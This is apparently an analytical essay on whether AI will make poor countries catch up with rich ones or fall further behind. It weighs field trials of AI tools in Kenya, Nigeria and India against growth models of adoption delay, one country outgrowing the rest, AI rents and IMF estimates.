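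Simple advice can work too. In a trial at 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers who could use a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more about their health and sought care more often.

These successes partly reflect what researchers measured. Screening more people or getting more of them to a specialist is easier than making them healthier. The Kenyan clinicians' tool would also have looked successful if the researchers had measured only whether notes improved.

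### Forecasts and farm advice

Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana need to know when the monsoon will start before they decide how much land to plant. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues randomly assigned 250 villages to receive a forecast, insurance against a late monsoon, or neither. The forecast came about 40 days ahead, and in tests on the past fifty years it was right about 73 percent of the time, according to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials on poverty.

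Farmers who learned that the monsoon would come later than they had expected planted less land and spent less on some supplies. The World Bank says the benefits were more than half those of large irrigation schemes.

The Bank presents this trial in a discussion of AI, but the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research made the forecast using what Global Issues' *Indias Farmers Could Use Better Monsoon Forecasts* (2024) describes as semi-empirical modelling. The trial is therefore good evidence that forecasts are valuable, but not that AI makes them better. AI could make them much cheaper, since a trained weather model can run on a laptop, while conventional forecasting needs expensive computers.

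In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers by text message. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised comparison of 2,058 of these farmers in the state of Odisha. About half also got the forecast by voice call. Because both groups received the forecast, the comparison can measure the effect of adding calls but not the effect of the forecast itself.

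The largest claims for AI in farming come from weaker studies. Farmers who used Virtual Agronomist, an African chatbot, harvested 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as neighbours who didn't, but they had chosen to use it, and the World Bank cautions that they may already have been better farmers. A randomised evaluation of a phone advice service in Odisha found benefits of 9 to 15 times the cost, but the service began without AI and added it later, so much of the benefit may not come from AI. The sums may also be small. If the service costs 15 cents per farmer a year, as the Bank says it can, the benefit is only $1.35 to $2.25 per farmer a year.

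### Compared with gains in rich countries

AI helps poor countries catch up only if it brings them larger percentage gains than it brings rich ones. None of these trials used the same tool and test in a rich country, so only rough comparisons are possible.

Tutoring fits the scarcity argument best. The three estimated effects from Nigeria and Ghana average 0.29 standard deviations, and the ten from the United States average about 0.14. But the American studies tested programs from before ChatGPT, and one of those programs relied heavily on human tutors, so the difference may come from the technology rather than the country.

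American doctors have also had trouble using AI advice. In a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, although GPT-4 alone did better than either group. This suggests that local conditions are not the main reason for the weak results in Kenya and Nigeria.

AI eye screening helps in rich countries too. In a trial in Baltimore, every young diabetic who was offered an AI eye exam during a clinic visit completed it, compared with 22 percent of those referred to an eye doctor. The United States has far more eye doctors per person than Rwanda, but many patients still don't see one. Expert care can therefore be hard for some people to get even in a rich country, which weakens the argument that AI must help poor countries more.

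### Gaps in the evidence

The World Bank reports that a GPT-5-assisted search of more than 280,000 scientific papers found nearly 10,000 about AI in health care. Only 57 of these tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in poor settings, and only 17 of those measured a causal effect on patients' health, on the amount or quality of care, or on its cost. Even fewer may have measured whether patients got healthier. The Bank considers chatbots for frontline clinicians "not yet a priority" but sees strong support for using AI in tutoring and medical imaging.

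The trials were also short. The Kenyan clinics followed patients for two weeks, the business trial ran for two months after owners got the adviser, and the Nigerian students studied for six weeks. Small gains could add up over years if clinicians and students learn from AI, or disappear if they come to depend on it.

A trial with a few hundred people also can't show what would happen to a whole economy. If a car wash in Nairobi earns 15 percent more by taking customers from the one across the road, giving both owners the AI adviser may not raise their combined profits. On the other hand, a trial at a few schools would miss the new employers that a better-educated workforce could attract.

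The models in these trials were also much weaker than today's. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but the Kenyan clinicians often ignored advice that was already good. AI may have to do more of the work itself, instead of giving advice, before weaker users gain as much as stronger ones, but the trials of chatbots for clinicians and business owners did not test this.

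## What a delay in adoption does when the leaders' growth speeds up

In most of the trials in poorer countries, AI gave advice and people did the work. If machines came to do most of the work, the leading economies might grow much faster than the 2 percent or so a year they have grown since the nineteenth century. A delay in adopting AI would then leave a country much further behind them in income. If all countries grow at 2 percent a year, one that is ten years behind the leaders is 18 percent poorer than they are. If all grow at 18 percent, a rate two economists have calculated for a fully automated economy, it is more than 80 percent poorer.

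That comparison assumes the delay stays at ten years. Faster growth in the leading countries might make technology spread faster, but economists' models differ on whether it would.

### Closing part of the gap each year

*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) contains two of the earliest models of catching up. In the first, a follower uses the technology that was the best available some years ago, and the lag is shorter where managers are better educated. American farmers with more schooling had adopted new methods sooner, and Nelson and Phelps thought this was because they were better at telling good ideas from bad ones. (The Kenyan business owners who profited from AI advice seem to have had the same advantage.) But Nelson and Phelps found it unreasonable to assume, as this model does, that the lag doesn't depend on how profitable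 the unused technology is.

In their second model, a follower closes a fixed fraction of its technology gap each year. If that fraction is p, then

follower's growth = p × (frontier − follower) ÷ follower

The further the follower falls behind, the larger the gap is compared with what it already has, and the faster it grows. It stops falling behind once it is growing as fast as the frontier. Setting its growth equal to the frontier's growth rate, g, and rearranging gives the level at which it settles:

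follower ÷ frontier = p ÷ (p + g)

Suppose p is 4 percent. The follower settles at 67 percent of the frontier if the frontier grows at 2 percent a year, but at only 18 percent if the frontier grows at 18 percent. Most of that fall would happen in the first ten years, which would leave the follower at about 24 percent. It wouldn't get poorer in absolute terms, because its own growth would also rise towards 18 percent. If p rose in proportion to g, from 4 to 36 percent, the follower would stay at 67 percent.

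In this model, faster growth at the frontier shortens the follower's lag in years even when p stays the same. At 2 percent growth, the follower is about 20 years behind the frontier. At 18 percent, it ends up only nine or ten years behind, but its relative position is much worse. So evidence that technologies now arrive sooner doesn't settle whether incomes will diverge.

Nelson and Phelps thought education mattered because it raises p, and they showed that the return to education is higher when technology improves faster. Doubling p from 4 to 8 percent makes the follower a fifth richer if the frontier grows at 2 percent, and about two-thirds richer if it grows at 18 percent.

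The formula becomes implausible for countries that are very far behind. With p at 4 percent, a country with a fiftieth of the frontier's technology would grow by almost 200 percent a year. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, therefore tried a version in which borrowing technology can add only so much:

follower's growth = growth from its own inventions + c × (1 − follower ÷ leader)

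Borrowing never adds more than c to the follower's growth, however far behind the follower is. If c plus the growth from the follower's own inventions is less than the leader's growth, the gap between them widens without limit.

Benhabib and Spiegel fitted both versions to the productivity of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the one with a limit fitted better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind. This is a weak test, as they acknowledge, because they estimated the threshold from the same data. By 1995, only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger still had too little schooling to catch up.

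But the threshold depends on how fast the leader grows. Even in East Asia, growth rarely stayed above 10 percent a year for long. If that is close to the fastest a country can grow by borrowing technology, every other country, including rich ones, would fall further behind for as long as the leader grew at 18 percent.

*Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century* (Lucas 2000) forecasts incomes over the century with a much more optimistic model. In that model, a country that has begun to industrialise grows at the leader's rate plus a bonus that is larger the further behind it is. If the leader's growth jumped to 18 percent, the follower's would jump at once and the gap would keep closing.

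There is little historical evidence for choosing between these formulas. Growth in the leading economies has stayed near 2 percent a year for well over a century, so nobody has seen what follower countries do when it rises ninefold.

### A ten-year delay in a takeoff

Latham-Proença uses a fixed lag, like the first of Nelson and Phelps's models, but derives it from profitability. His technical note accompanies his post for Coefficient Giving, *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). He makes grants at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to speed up growth in poorer countries.

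He treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving trucks and filing taxes. A firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Machine costs keep falling, so the share of tasks done by machines rises along an S-curve. Poorer countries follow the same curve some years later, because workers there cost less and machines cost more to buy and run. In his central case, machines take over all remaining tasks in the leading countries within 15 years, and growth there rises from 2 to 18 percent a year. He allows a few years for research and software, then roughly another decade for power plants, factories, regulation and the reorganisation of firms.

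To isolate the cost of the delay, he compares a poor country with itself. Call the extra growth from AI b(t), where t is the number of years since the takeoff began. Without a delay, the country grows at its ordinary rate plus b(t). With a delay of D years, it grows at its ordinary rate plus b(t − D). Ordinary growth is the same in both cases and cancels out. The only difference left is the extra growth of the most recent D years, which the country has already had in the first case and is still waiting for in the second. Once the boost has levelled off at B percentage points a year, this difference is B × D in logarithms, so

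income without the delay ÷ income with the delay = e^(B × D)

In the central case B is 16 points and D is 10 years, so the ratio is e^1.6, or 4.95. The post compares this to a bicycle race, where two riders 30 seconds apart are much further apart in metres going downhill, even if neither pedals harder than the other.

With less automation, the ratio is much smaller. Latham-Proença has no evidence on how fast a partly automated economy would grow, so he draws a smooth curve between 2 and 18 percent. His formulas then give these ratios:

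| Share of remaining tasks that machines take over | Leaders' final growth | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 12.1% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 18% | 2.2 | 5.0 | 24.5 |

Even with a ratio of 5, the delayed country would grow much richer with AI than without it, while falling much further behind the leaders. Average income in developing countries other than China is about $4,200. On his central settings, it would reach about $22,000 after 25 years with the delay and about $108,000 without it. If AI added nothing to growth, it would reach only about $7,800 over the same period.

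Latham-Proença estimates that cutting the delay by one year would be worth $42.6 trillion in present value, more than a third of current annual world output. That figure depends on his central case, which he considers too fragile to take literally.

### Where the ten years come from

Latham-Proença starts from the six to eight years that separated slow from fast adopters of the internet, computers and mobile phones in Comin and Mestieri's data. He adds a few years because poorer countries use technology less intensively, and arrives at a delay of ten years. He also considers delays of 15 or 20 years a serious possibility.

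The fit is loose because a country that will always have half as many machines for the size of its economy is using less of the technology, not adopting it later. In the model, a permanent shortfall would mean that machines take over fewer tasks there. If machines ended up doing all remaining tasks in rich countries and 75 percent of them in poor ones, the AI boost to growth would be about six percentage points a year smaller in the poor countries. The income ratio would then double roughly every 12 years for as long as that lasted, which no fixed delay would cause. Latham-Proença counts the shortfall as extra years to keep the model simple, and he calls this conservative.

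He also has a second route to the ten years, through the cost of machines. Machines start to pay later where wages are low, and how much later depends on how fast their cost falls:

delay = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

The cost disadvantage is how many times higher the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is in the poorer country. A tenfold disadvantage and a halving time of three years give a delay of ten years. Latham-Proença offers this as a cross-check, but nobody has measured the tenfold figure. Elsewhere in the note he derives it from the ten-year delay, so the check adds very little.

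### If machine costs fall faster

A weakness in the argument is that the fall in machine costs that causes the model's takeoff also shortens the delay. By the formula, if costs fell three times as fast, halving every year, the ten-year delay would shrink to 3.3 years, and the final income ratio would be about 1.7 instead of 4.95.

In Latham-Proença's note, the total loss of welfare rises by nearly half when the takeoff takes 5 years instead of 15. This result keeps the delay at ten years, though he concedes that combining a fast takeoff with a long delay strains the model. If the delay shrank in proportion to the takeoff, his formulas would give a loss about 40 percent smaller than in the central case. So faster progress in AI could be better or worse for the relative position of poor countries, depending on how much the delay shrinks with it.

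The delay probably wouldn't shrink quite in proportion, because some of it has little to do with the price of machines. A factory without reliable electricity can't use a robot, however cheap it is. Latham-Proença expects that huge profits would lead firms to adopt sooner if they were only waiting for adoption to become profitable. He expects much less change where a country lacks power, skills or dollars, or where manufacturers sell their limited supply of machines to rich customers first. Suppose half of the ten years comes from costs and half from these other obstacles. If costs fell three times as fast, the delay would be about 6.7 years and the income ratio about 2.9.

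AI might also remove some of those obstacles. A chemical plant in Nigeria that can't find enough chemical engineers might let an AI system do part of their work. Latham-Proença hopes for this but doubts that it would outweigh expensive machines, low wages and missing infrastructure. The experiments in Kenya and Nigeria partly support his doubt, since clinicians there often failed to benefit from good advice, but that evidence doesn't apply to a system that runs the plant itself.

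### Followers that never finish the curve

Every country in the model eventually automates as much as the leaders do. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the post, objected that this has seldom happened. Many countries still haven't fully adopted electricity or computers, generations after the leaders did. He added that the few countries that caught up usually began by using cheap labour to make goods for export, and that AI could stop others from doing the same by taking over that work.

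Latham-Proença agrees that his assumption is probably too optimistic. He kept it to avoid guessing more numbers, and because dropping it would widen the gap and so strengthen his case. Dropping it would also weaken his claim about the value of a faster start, since a country whose adoption stalls halfway needs more than an earlier start.

Trade could instead help poorer countries, if booming economies bought more from them. He expects this to benefit mainly countries that sell minerals, energy or tourism, because automated factories in rich countries and China would compete with cheap labour elsewhere. He thinks rich countries are unlikely to regulate AI so heavily that poorer ones with weaker rules overtake them, because the United States, China and Europe are competing with one another. If it did happen, he thinks Gulf states would be better placed to benefit than the poorest countries.

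Latham-Proença makes a larger concession about robots, accepting that his main point would matter much less if AI automated office work but not physical work. The takeoff would then stop early, and poorer countries could specialise in goods that still needed manual labour.

### After the takeoff

In the central case the gap stops widening 25 years after the takeoff begins, when poor countries have finally received the whole boost. Nothing in the model says what happens next, and Coefficient Giving describes four possibilities:

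- **Plateau.** Growth stays high everywhere, and the delayed countries remain at about a fifth of the income they would have had.
- **Fade.** Growth in the leading countries falls back to normal. Poorer countries still have some years of fast growth ahead of them, so the gap caused by the delay closes.
- **Singularity.** Growth in the leading countries keeps speeding up, and the gap keeps widening.
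- **Convergence.** Growth stays high everywhere but is highest in poorer countries, which catch up.

The first two centuries of the Industrial Revolution were closest to a plateau, because growth in the leading countries rose to about 2 percent a year and stayed there. After a takeoff at 18 percent a year, a fade seems likely at some point. An economy growing that fast would be about 15 million times as large after a century, and it would run short of land, energy or raw materials long before then. Once growth faded, late adopters would eventually close the part of the gap that their delay had caused, though two generations might live and die before they did.

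Countries would converge at high growth rates only if growth came mainly from ideas that anyone can copy for free. Latham-Proença thinks it unwise to count on this, because the gains during the takeoff come from expensive machines that somebody owns.

The gap could also become permanent for political reasons. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2021 that whoever holds power after a transition to advanced AI might be able to keep it indefinitely. In that case, a lead of a few years during the transition would matter more than any later change in growth.

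### One country outgrowing all the others

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks what would happen if AI and robots could do both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to make more workers, in the form of chips and robots, which would produce more output. Davidson expects growth to speed up as an economy gets larger, and he illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

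Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is the country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so it doubles each time output doubles. Suppose one economy starts twice as large as another and grows at 3 percent a year, which means that the smaller one starts at 1.5 percent:

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
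|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 20 | 250 | 71 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |
| 33 | 10,000 | 99 | 101 |

The larger economy's output would become infinite a few months later, so the equation can describe only a limited period. It also favours large economies rather than rich ones. India would therefore pull away from Switzerland, although the average Swiss person is far richer.

Trade changes who pulls ahead, because countries that trade freely behave more like one large economy than like several small ones. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it cut itself off, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or a bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over half.

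He also thinks the United States could get there alone. Britain's share of world output, he writes, rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. (Eight times a quarter would be more than the whole, so he multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which goes from 1:3 to 8:3.)

His figures for Britain, 1 percent in 1500 and 8 percent in 1900, don't support this well. Angus Maddison put Britain at about 5 percent by 1820, so more than half of the rise came before most of the factories and railways were built. Western Europe's share went from 23.6 percent in 1820 to 33.5 percent in 1913, according to the news site Silicon Canals, which cites Maddison's tables. The same change would take the United States from 25 to about 35 percent. The combined share of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand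 rose much more, from 1.9 to 21.7 percent, partly because millions of immigrants settled there. AI could have a similar effect, since a country might add artificial workers even faster than it could add immigrants. A rise to 70 percent is therefore possible, but Britain's history gives little reason to expect it.

A bloc with more than half of world output would still need things that only outsiders make. Nobody could quickly replace ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade might cut output to a third, but if output later doubled every year, the leader would recover within a couple of years. A leader in that position could probably get good terms without breaking off trade.

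Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. They can buy the leader's products, take them apart and read its research, while the leader has to invent everything itself. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century partly for this reason, and DeepSeek learned from American methods when it built its R1 model. To prevent copying, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales abroad.

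Those sales would be hard to resist, since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. German engineers might use an American AI to learn how to build better robots in an existing factory. American companies might take much of the profit, but the robots would be in Germany, which could tax them and use them to make more. Forethought therefore tentatively concludes that one country could outgrow the rest only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Davidson thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extended their current chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

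Critics of the essay replied that copying might be too slow to matter. If AI made technology advance a hundred times faster than normal in the leading country, and engineers elsewhere still needed a year to take a product apart and reproduce it, their version would be behind by what used to be a hundred years of progress. Spying would also get harder if AI systems did the secret work and few people understood it.

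Davidson answered that followers would have AI too. Copying starts with more clues than inventing, so he saw no reason for AI to speed up inventing but not copying. The two sides were partly imagining different situations. If followers have AI about as good as the leader's, p in the Nelson–Phelps model could rise roughly in step with g. But if they get it six months late, while technology advances a hundred times faster than normal, they are behind by what would once have been 50 years of progress.

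The best AI models are now a few months ahead of their open-weight rivals, which is harmless for most purposes because the rest of the economy changes slowly. The same gap could be decisive in a takeoff as fast as the one these critics imagine, but it would matter far less in Latham-Proença's scenario, which takes 15 years and depends mostly on building physical things.

Even a country that produced nearly everything might not be able to dominate the others. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and perhaps a thousand times as large as North Korea's, but both countries have nuclear weapons, and the United States can't simply tell either what to do. A large enough technological lead might eventually overcome that deterrent.

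Davidson also describes how a temporary economic lead could become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If one country had 90 percent of world output when it became possible to collect the rest, it could claim 90 percent of that energy or more. Other countries would eventually catch up in technology as the leader ran out of things to invent, but they could still be permanently poorer because the leader held most of the energy. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of output could take nearly everything in space or only 60 percent of it.

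### How much faster growth might become

Forecasts of how far AI will raise growth differ much more than estimates of the delay do. The 18 percent in Latham-Proença's central case comes from a 2024 simulation by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which machines can replace all labour. In their simulated economy, $2 worth of machines produces $1 of output a year, a tenth of the machines wear out each year, and people eventually invest 56 percent of everything they produce:

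growth = 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18

Countries today invest about a quarter of their output on average. At that rate, the same fully automated economy would grow by only 2.5 percent a year, so full automation doesn't guarantee explosive growth. People would surely invest more, though, if machines earned such high returns. Latham-Proença uses the 18 percent as a published benchmark, not as a forecast. Growth could also be faster than 18 percent. In a 2026 paper, Davidson, Korinek and two other economists found that growth could keep accelerating if AI also automated research.

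Most economists expect far less. According to Coefficient Giving, mainstream estimates put AI's effect on growth at tenths of a percentage point a year. If the boost were 0.3 points, a ten-year delay would leave a country about 3 percent poorer than it would otherwise be. In the International Monetary Fund's high-adoption scenario for sub-Saharan Africa, AI raises output by about 4 percent in total over ten years. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, AI experts predicted growth of about 5 percent a year in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, and economists predicted less. A rise from 2 to 5 percent with a ten-year delay gives an income ratio of 1.35.

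Latham-Proença replies that people who expected rapid progress in AI have been right more often over the past five years than the sceptics. That is a fair point about what AI can do, but weaker evidence about economic growth, which also depends on how quickly firms reorganise and how much they invest. He also notes that the lower forecasts don't assume full automation, so they don't contradict his result about what would follow from it.

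If the lower forecasts are right, the delay matters much less than whether a country ever uses AI well. Suppose AI raises output by 4 percent over ten years and then has no further effect. A country that starts ten years late is at most about 4 percent poorer than if it had started on time, and it catches up ten years after it starts. A country that never puts AI to productive use stays permanently without the 4 percent gain.

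## Who gains when every country can use AI

Even if AI reached every country on the same day, incomes could still diverge, because countries differ in the work their people do and in how much of the technology they own. Economists who have modelled this disagree about what would happen to wages, mostly because they make different assumptions about which workers AI would replace.

### A world in which wages converge

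The Heckscher–Ohlin model is a standard way to work out how trade affects wages. In the model, countries export goods that make heavy use of whatever they have plenty of. Taiwan has many engineers and exports microchips, while Bangladesh has many workers with little formal education and exports T-shirts. Trade also equalises pay for the same kind of work, because workers in different countries compete through the goods they make. One country is then richer than another only because a larger share of its people are skilled, meaning they do jobs that require a formal education.

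Suppose the world has 100 workers. The rich North has 20, of whom 12 are skilled, and the South has 80, of whom 18 are skilled. Skilled workers earn 60 percent of world income and unskilled workers earn the other 40 percent. If world income is $100, each skilled worker earns $2 and each unskilled worker about $0.57. Average income is then $1.43 in the North and $0.89 in the South, a ratio of 1.6. The real gap is much larger, partly because people in poor countries earn less for the same work.

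If there is also an unlimited supply of AI that can do any skilled job but no unskilled ones, skilled wages fall as AI does more of the skilled work, until they equal unskilled wages. After that, skilled workers move into unskilled jobs. In the end AI does all the skilled work, all 100 people do unskilled work, and wages are the same in the North and the South.

### Who receives the AI rents

The 60 percent of income that skilled workers used to earn now goes to whoever owns the AI models, chips and data centres. Economists call this income AI rents. If the North owns 80 percent of the AI, average incomes diverge although wages have converged:

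| For every $100 of world income | North, per person | South, per person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1.43 | $0.89 | 1.6 |
| After AI, wages only | $0.40 | $0.40 | 1.0 |
| After AI, if the South owns 20% of it | $2.80 | $0.55 | 5.1 |
| After AI, if the South owns two-thirds of it | $1.40 | $0.90 | 1.6 |

World income would be far more than $100 by then. If the South owned only 20 percent of the AI, its people would still be better off than before as long as world income had risen by more than 62 percent. But the South would need to own about two-thirds of the AI to keep the gap from widening. It would need that much because it has 80 percent of the people, so even 80 percent of the rents would give it only an equal share per person. Somewhat less than 80 percent would be enough to keep the gap from widening because the South's wages would have caught up.

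The exact threshold depends on how many skilled workers each side starts with, but it is probably far above what the South owns now. In the March 2025 survey of large AI computing systems, countries other than the United States, including China, together had about a quarter of the computing power, and some of that was in Europe and Japan.

A country doesn't need its own AI models to receive AI rents. Its pension fund could buy shares in AI companies, or its firms could make a part that chip factories need. A foreign-owned data centre helps much less, because the host country earns money mainly from land and electricity, and that income hardly changes if AI becomes more valuable.

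The main objection is that AI's owners might not earn large rents. If many companies offer equally good AI, competition will push its price down towards the cost of running it, and the gains will go to users. In the example, with the North still owning 80 percent of the AI, the gap widens only if rents exceed about 14 percent of world income. If competition held rents to 10 percent and the rest reached everyone through lower prices, the ratio would fall from 1.6 to 1.4.

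AI rents are far below 14 percent of world income today. The chipmaker Nvidia had sales of about $130 billion in the year to January 2025, or about 0.1 percent of world output. Cheap open-weight models suggest that competition among AI developers is strong. But competition seems weaker in chips, where Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after paying the direct costs of its products.

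The model also leaves out a lot. By recent estimates, differences in skills account for only about half of the income differences between countries, so AI could eliminate the reward for skill and still leave a large gap. Nothing in the model grows except AI, so a country in it can't educate its people, build factories or move into more profitable industries, which is how poor countries have usually caught up.

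### When robots replace unskilled workers

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) reaches a gloomier conclusion about wages and output in poor countries. It represents AI as "robots", meaning any machine or software that can substitute for a worker. In the model, robots become twice as productive in a rich region and a poor region at the same time. In the basic version, all workers are alike, and the rich region is 15 times as rich as the poor one only because it uses its workers and machines more productively.

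Firms use more robots where wages are high:

robots per worker in the rich region ÷ robots per worker in the poor region = (rich wage ÷ poor wage)^σ

The exponent σ measures how easily firms can swap workers for robots. Wages in the rich region are about 14 times as high, so if σ is 3, the rich region has nearly 3,000 times as many robots per worker. In the model, robots account for 4 percent of income there and only about 0.02 percent in the poor region. Better robots therefore help the rich region a lot and the poor region very little. Output in the rich region ends up 39 percent higher.

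The result depends heavily on σ. If σ is 1, both regions gain equally. Alonso and colleagues compared wages with the number of industrial robots in 43 countries and got a rough estimate of 1.65. That value would give the rich region about 80 times as many robots per worker. Their worst results for poor countries come from values of σ at the top of the range they consider plausible.

When σ is 3, output in the poor region also falls for a while. Better robots make investment in the rich region so profitable that savers in the poor region send their money abroad. The poor region's stock of buildings and ordinary machines shrinks, and its wages fall. Output eventually recovers, and people in the poor region can consume more than it produces because they earn interest on what they lent.

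A government could avoid the fall in output by stopping money from leaving the country, but its people would then lose almost all of the long-run gain in consumption because they would own none of the rich region's robots. As in the Heckscher–Ohlin example, a poor country does better if it owns some of the foreign machines. But the model treats each region as one average household. In a real country, the interest would go mainly to people with savings, while the fall in wages would hurt people without savings.

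In the fullest version of the model, robots replace unskilled workers and make skilled ones more productive. The poor region specialises in goods that need a lot of unskilled labour, and robots make these goods cheaper, so its exports buy fewer imports (a fall in its terms of trade). If robots can replace unskilled workers easily enough, output in the poor region falls permanently.

### Poorer in a richer world

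Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show with a simpler model how a country can lose from a technology that makes the world richer. World output depends on capital, K, and labour, L:

output = K^α × L^(1 − α)

Capital earns a share α of income, and labour earns the rest. A labour-saving invention raises α because capital takes over some of the work.

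Suppose the world has two units of capital per worker and the invention raises α from 0.4 to 0.5. World output rises by 7 percent, but labour's share of it falls from 60 to 50 percent, so workers' total income falls by 11 percent. The income of a country that has only labour to sell falls by the same proportion. A country that also owns capital earns more from its capital and less from its labour. In this example, its total income falls if it has less than about 47 percent of the world's average capital per worker.

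If the world had ten units of capital per worker instead of two, the same invention would raise workers' income by 5 percent. Labour would be so scarce compared with capital that the growth in output would outweigh the fall in labour's share. Labour-exporting countries would therefore not necessarily lose.

The losses may also be temporary. More productive capital gives people a reason to accumulate more of it, which raises wages again. If capital and labour were the only inputs to production and the long-run interest rate stayed the same, workers would always end up better off. But production also needs land and minerals, whose supply can't grow in the same way. Korinek and Stiglitz find that in the extreme case where machines can do everything people do, all the long-run gains from higher productivity go to the owners of natural resources. Some poor countries, such as the Democratic Republic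 of the Congo, have plenty of minerals and could do well in that case if the income reached their people.

Resource exporters could lose income, though. AI could help factories and power grids use less oil or metal, which would lower the prices of these exports. An oil exporter that relies on this income to buy food would suffer most, while a country that exports materials for chips might gain.

A government can tax those who gain from a technology and compensate those who lose within its own country, but no government can do this for the whole world. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* notes that large, sustained transfers from rich countries to poor ones have little precedent.

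### Which workers AI replaces

The models give different results for wages because they rest on opposite assumptions about which workers machines replace. In the Heckscher–Ohlin example, AI replaces skilled workers, whom rich countries have in abundance, so rich countries lose part of their advantage. In the fullest version of the robot model, machines replace unskilled workers, so poor countries' advantage shrinks. Alonso and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if robots replaced skilled workers instead, the relative price of the poor region's exports would rise.

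AI might also make skilled people more valuable rather than replace them. The IMF's *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025) argues that when machines make predictions or suggestions, people who can tell which suggestions are promising gain the most. Regions with many skilled workers and strong research institutions would then pull further ahead. The experiment with Kenyan business owners fits this account, since only the stronger ones profited from AI advice. The study of customer-support agents is evidence against it, because AI helped the least skilled most.

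Current AI is much better at office work than at physical work, so the first assumption, that AI replaces skilled workers, is more realistic for now. Cheap and capable robots would make the second more realistic. But the choice between these assumptions determines only what happens to wages and export prices. Even if AI replaces only skilled workers, firms have a stronger reason to automate where those workers are expensive, and most owners of AI still live in rich countries.

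### Free AI for firms that can use it

*Heterogeneous Bribery, Technology Choice, and Capital Accumulation* (Olimov, Tsai and Yang, 2025) is mainly about corruption, but it includes a test of what happens if every firm in the world gets AI free. In the model, new firms choose between a traditional technology that relies on labour and a modern one that relies on machines and costs more to run. They know that officials may demand bribes whose size depends on their choice. The model draws on surveys of about 37,000 firms in 148 countries.

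Free AI enters the model as a 20 percent rise in the productivity of modern firms everywhere, while bribery stays as it is:

| Change in the long run | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Capital stock | +32.6% | +27.3% |
| Output | +20.8% | +22.7% |
| of which from firms switching to modern technology | 5.8 points | 2.9 points |
| of which from everything else | 15.0 points | 19.8 points |
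| Consumption | +16.9% | +20.8% |

Poor countries invest more than rich ones because they have more traditional firms left to replace. Output still rises more in rich countries, where 76 percent of firms are already modern and benefit immediately, compared with 37 percent in poor countries. Consumption in poor countries lags further behind because more of their extra output goes into machines.

The income gap grows only slightly. If output per person in the rich country were ten times that in the poor country at the start, it would be about 10.2 times as high afterwards. The result also depends on the assumption that AI helps only modern firms. If a market trader could use a chatbot on her phone as profitably as a factory could use AI, the gap might narrow.

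Corruption matters more than AI in this model. If officials stopped taking bribes from modern firms, output would rise by 6.0 percent in low-income countries and 1.5 percent in high-income ones. If high-income countries started with 10 times the output of low-income ones, that ratio would fall to about 9.6.

### The IMF's estimates

The most detailed estimates come from Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. They feed assumptions about AI into a model of the world economy in which regions trade and invest. For each region and industry, the size of the productivity gain depends on three numbers:

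productivity gain = preparedness × exposure × access × a constant

Preparedness is an IMF index of a country's digital infrastructure, skills, regulation and capacity for innovation. Exposure is the share of jobs that AI could affect strongly, and access is whether a country can get AI technology. In the main scenario, every country has full access.

In services such as health care and retail, low-income countries score 0.35 for preparedness and 0.47 for exposure. The United States scores 0.77 and 0.67. Multiplying the numbers gives 0.16 and 0.52, so the same AI raises productivity in these services about a third as much in low-income countries. The main scenario has a pessimistic and an optimistic version, depending on how much AI raises productivity overall:

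| Extra output after ten years | Small gains from AI | Large gains from AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies outside Europe* | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging economies in Asia and nearby regions | 1.0% | 3.0% |
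| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Rest of the world, mainly poor countries | 0.7% | 2.2% |

*Includes Britain, Norway and Iceland.

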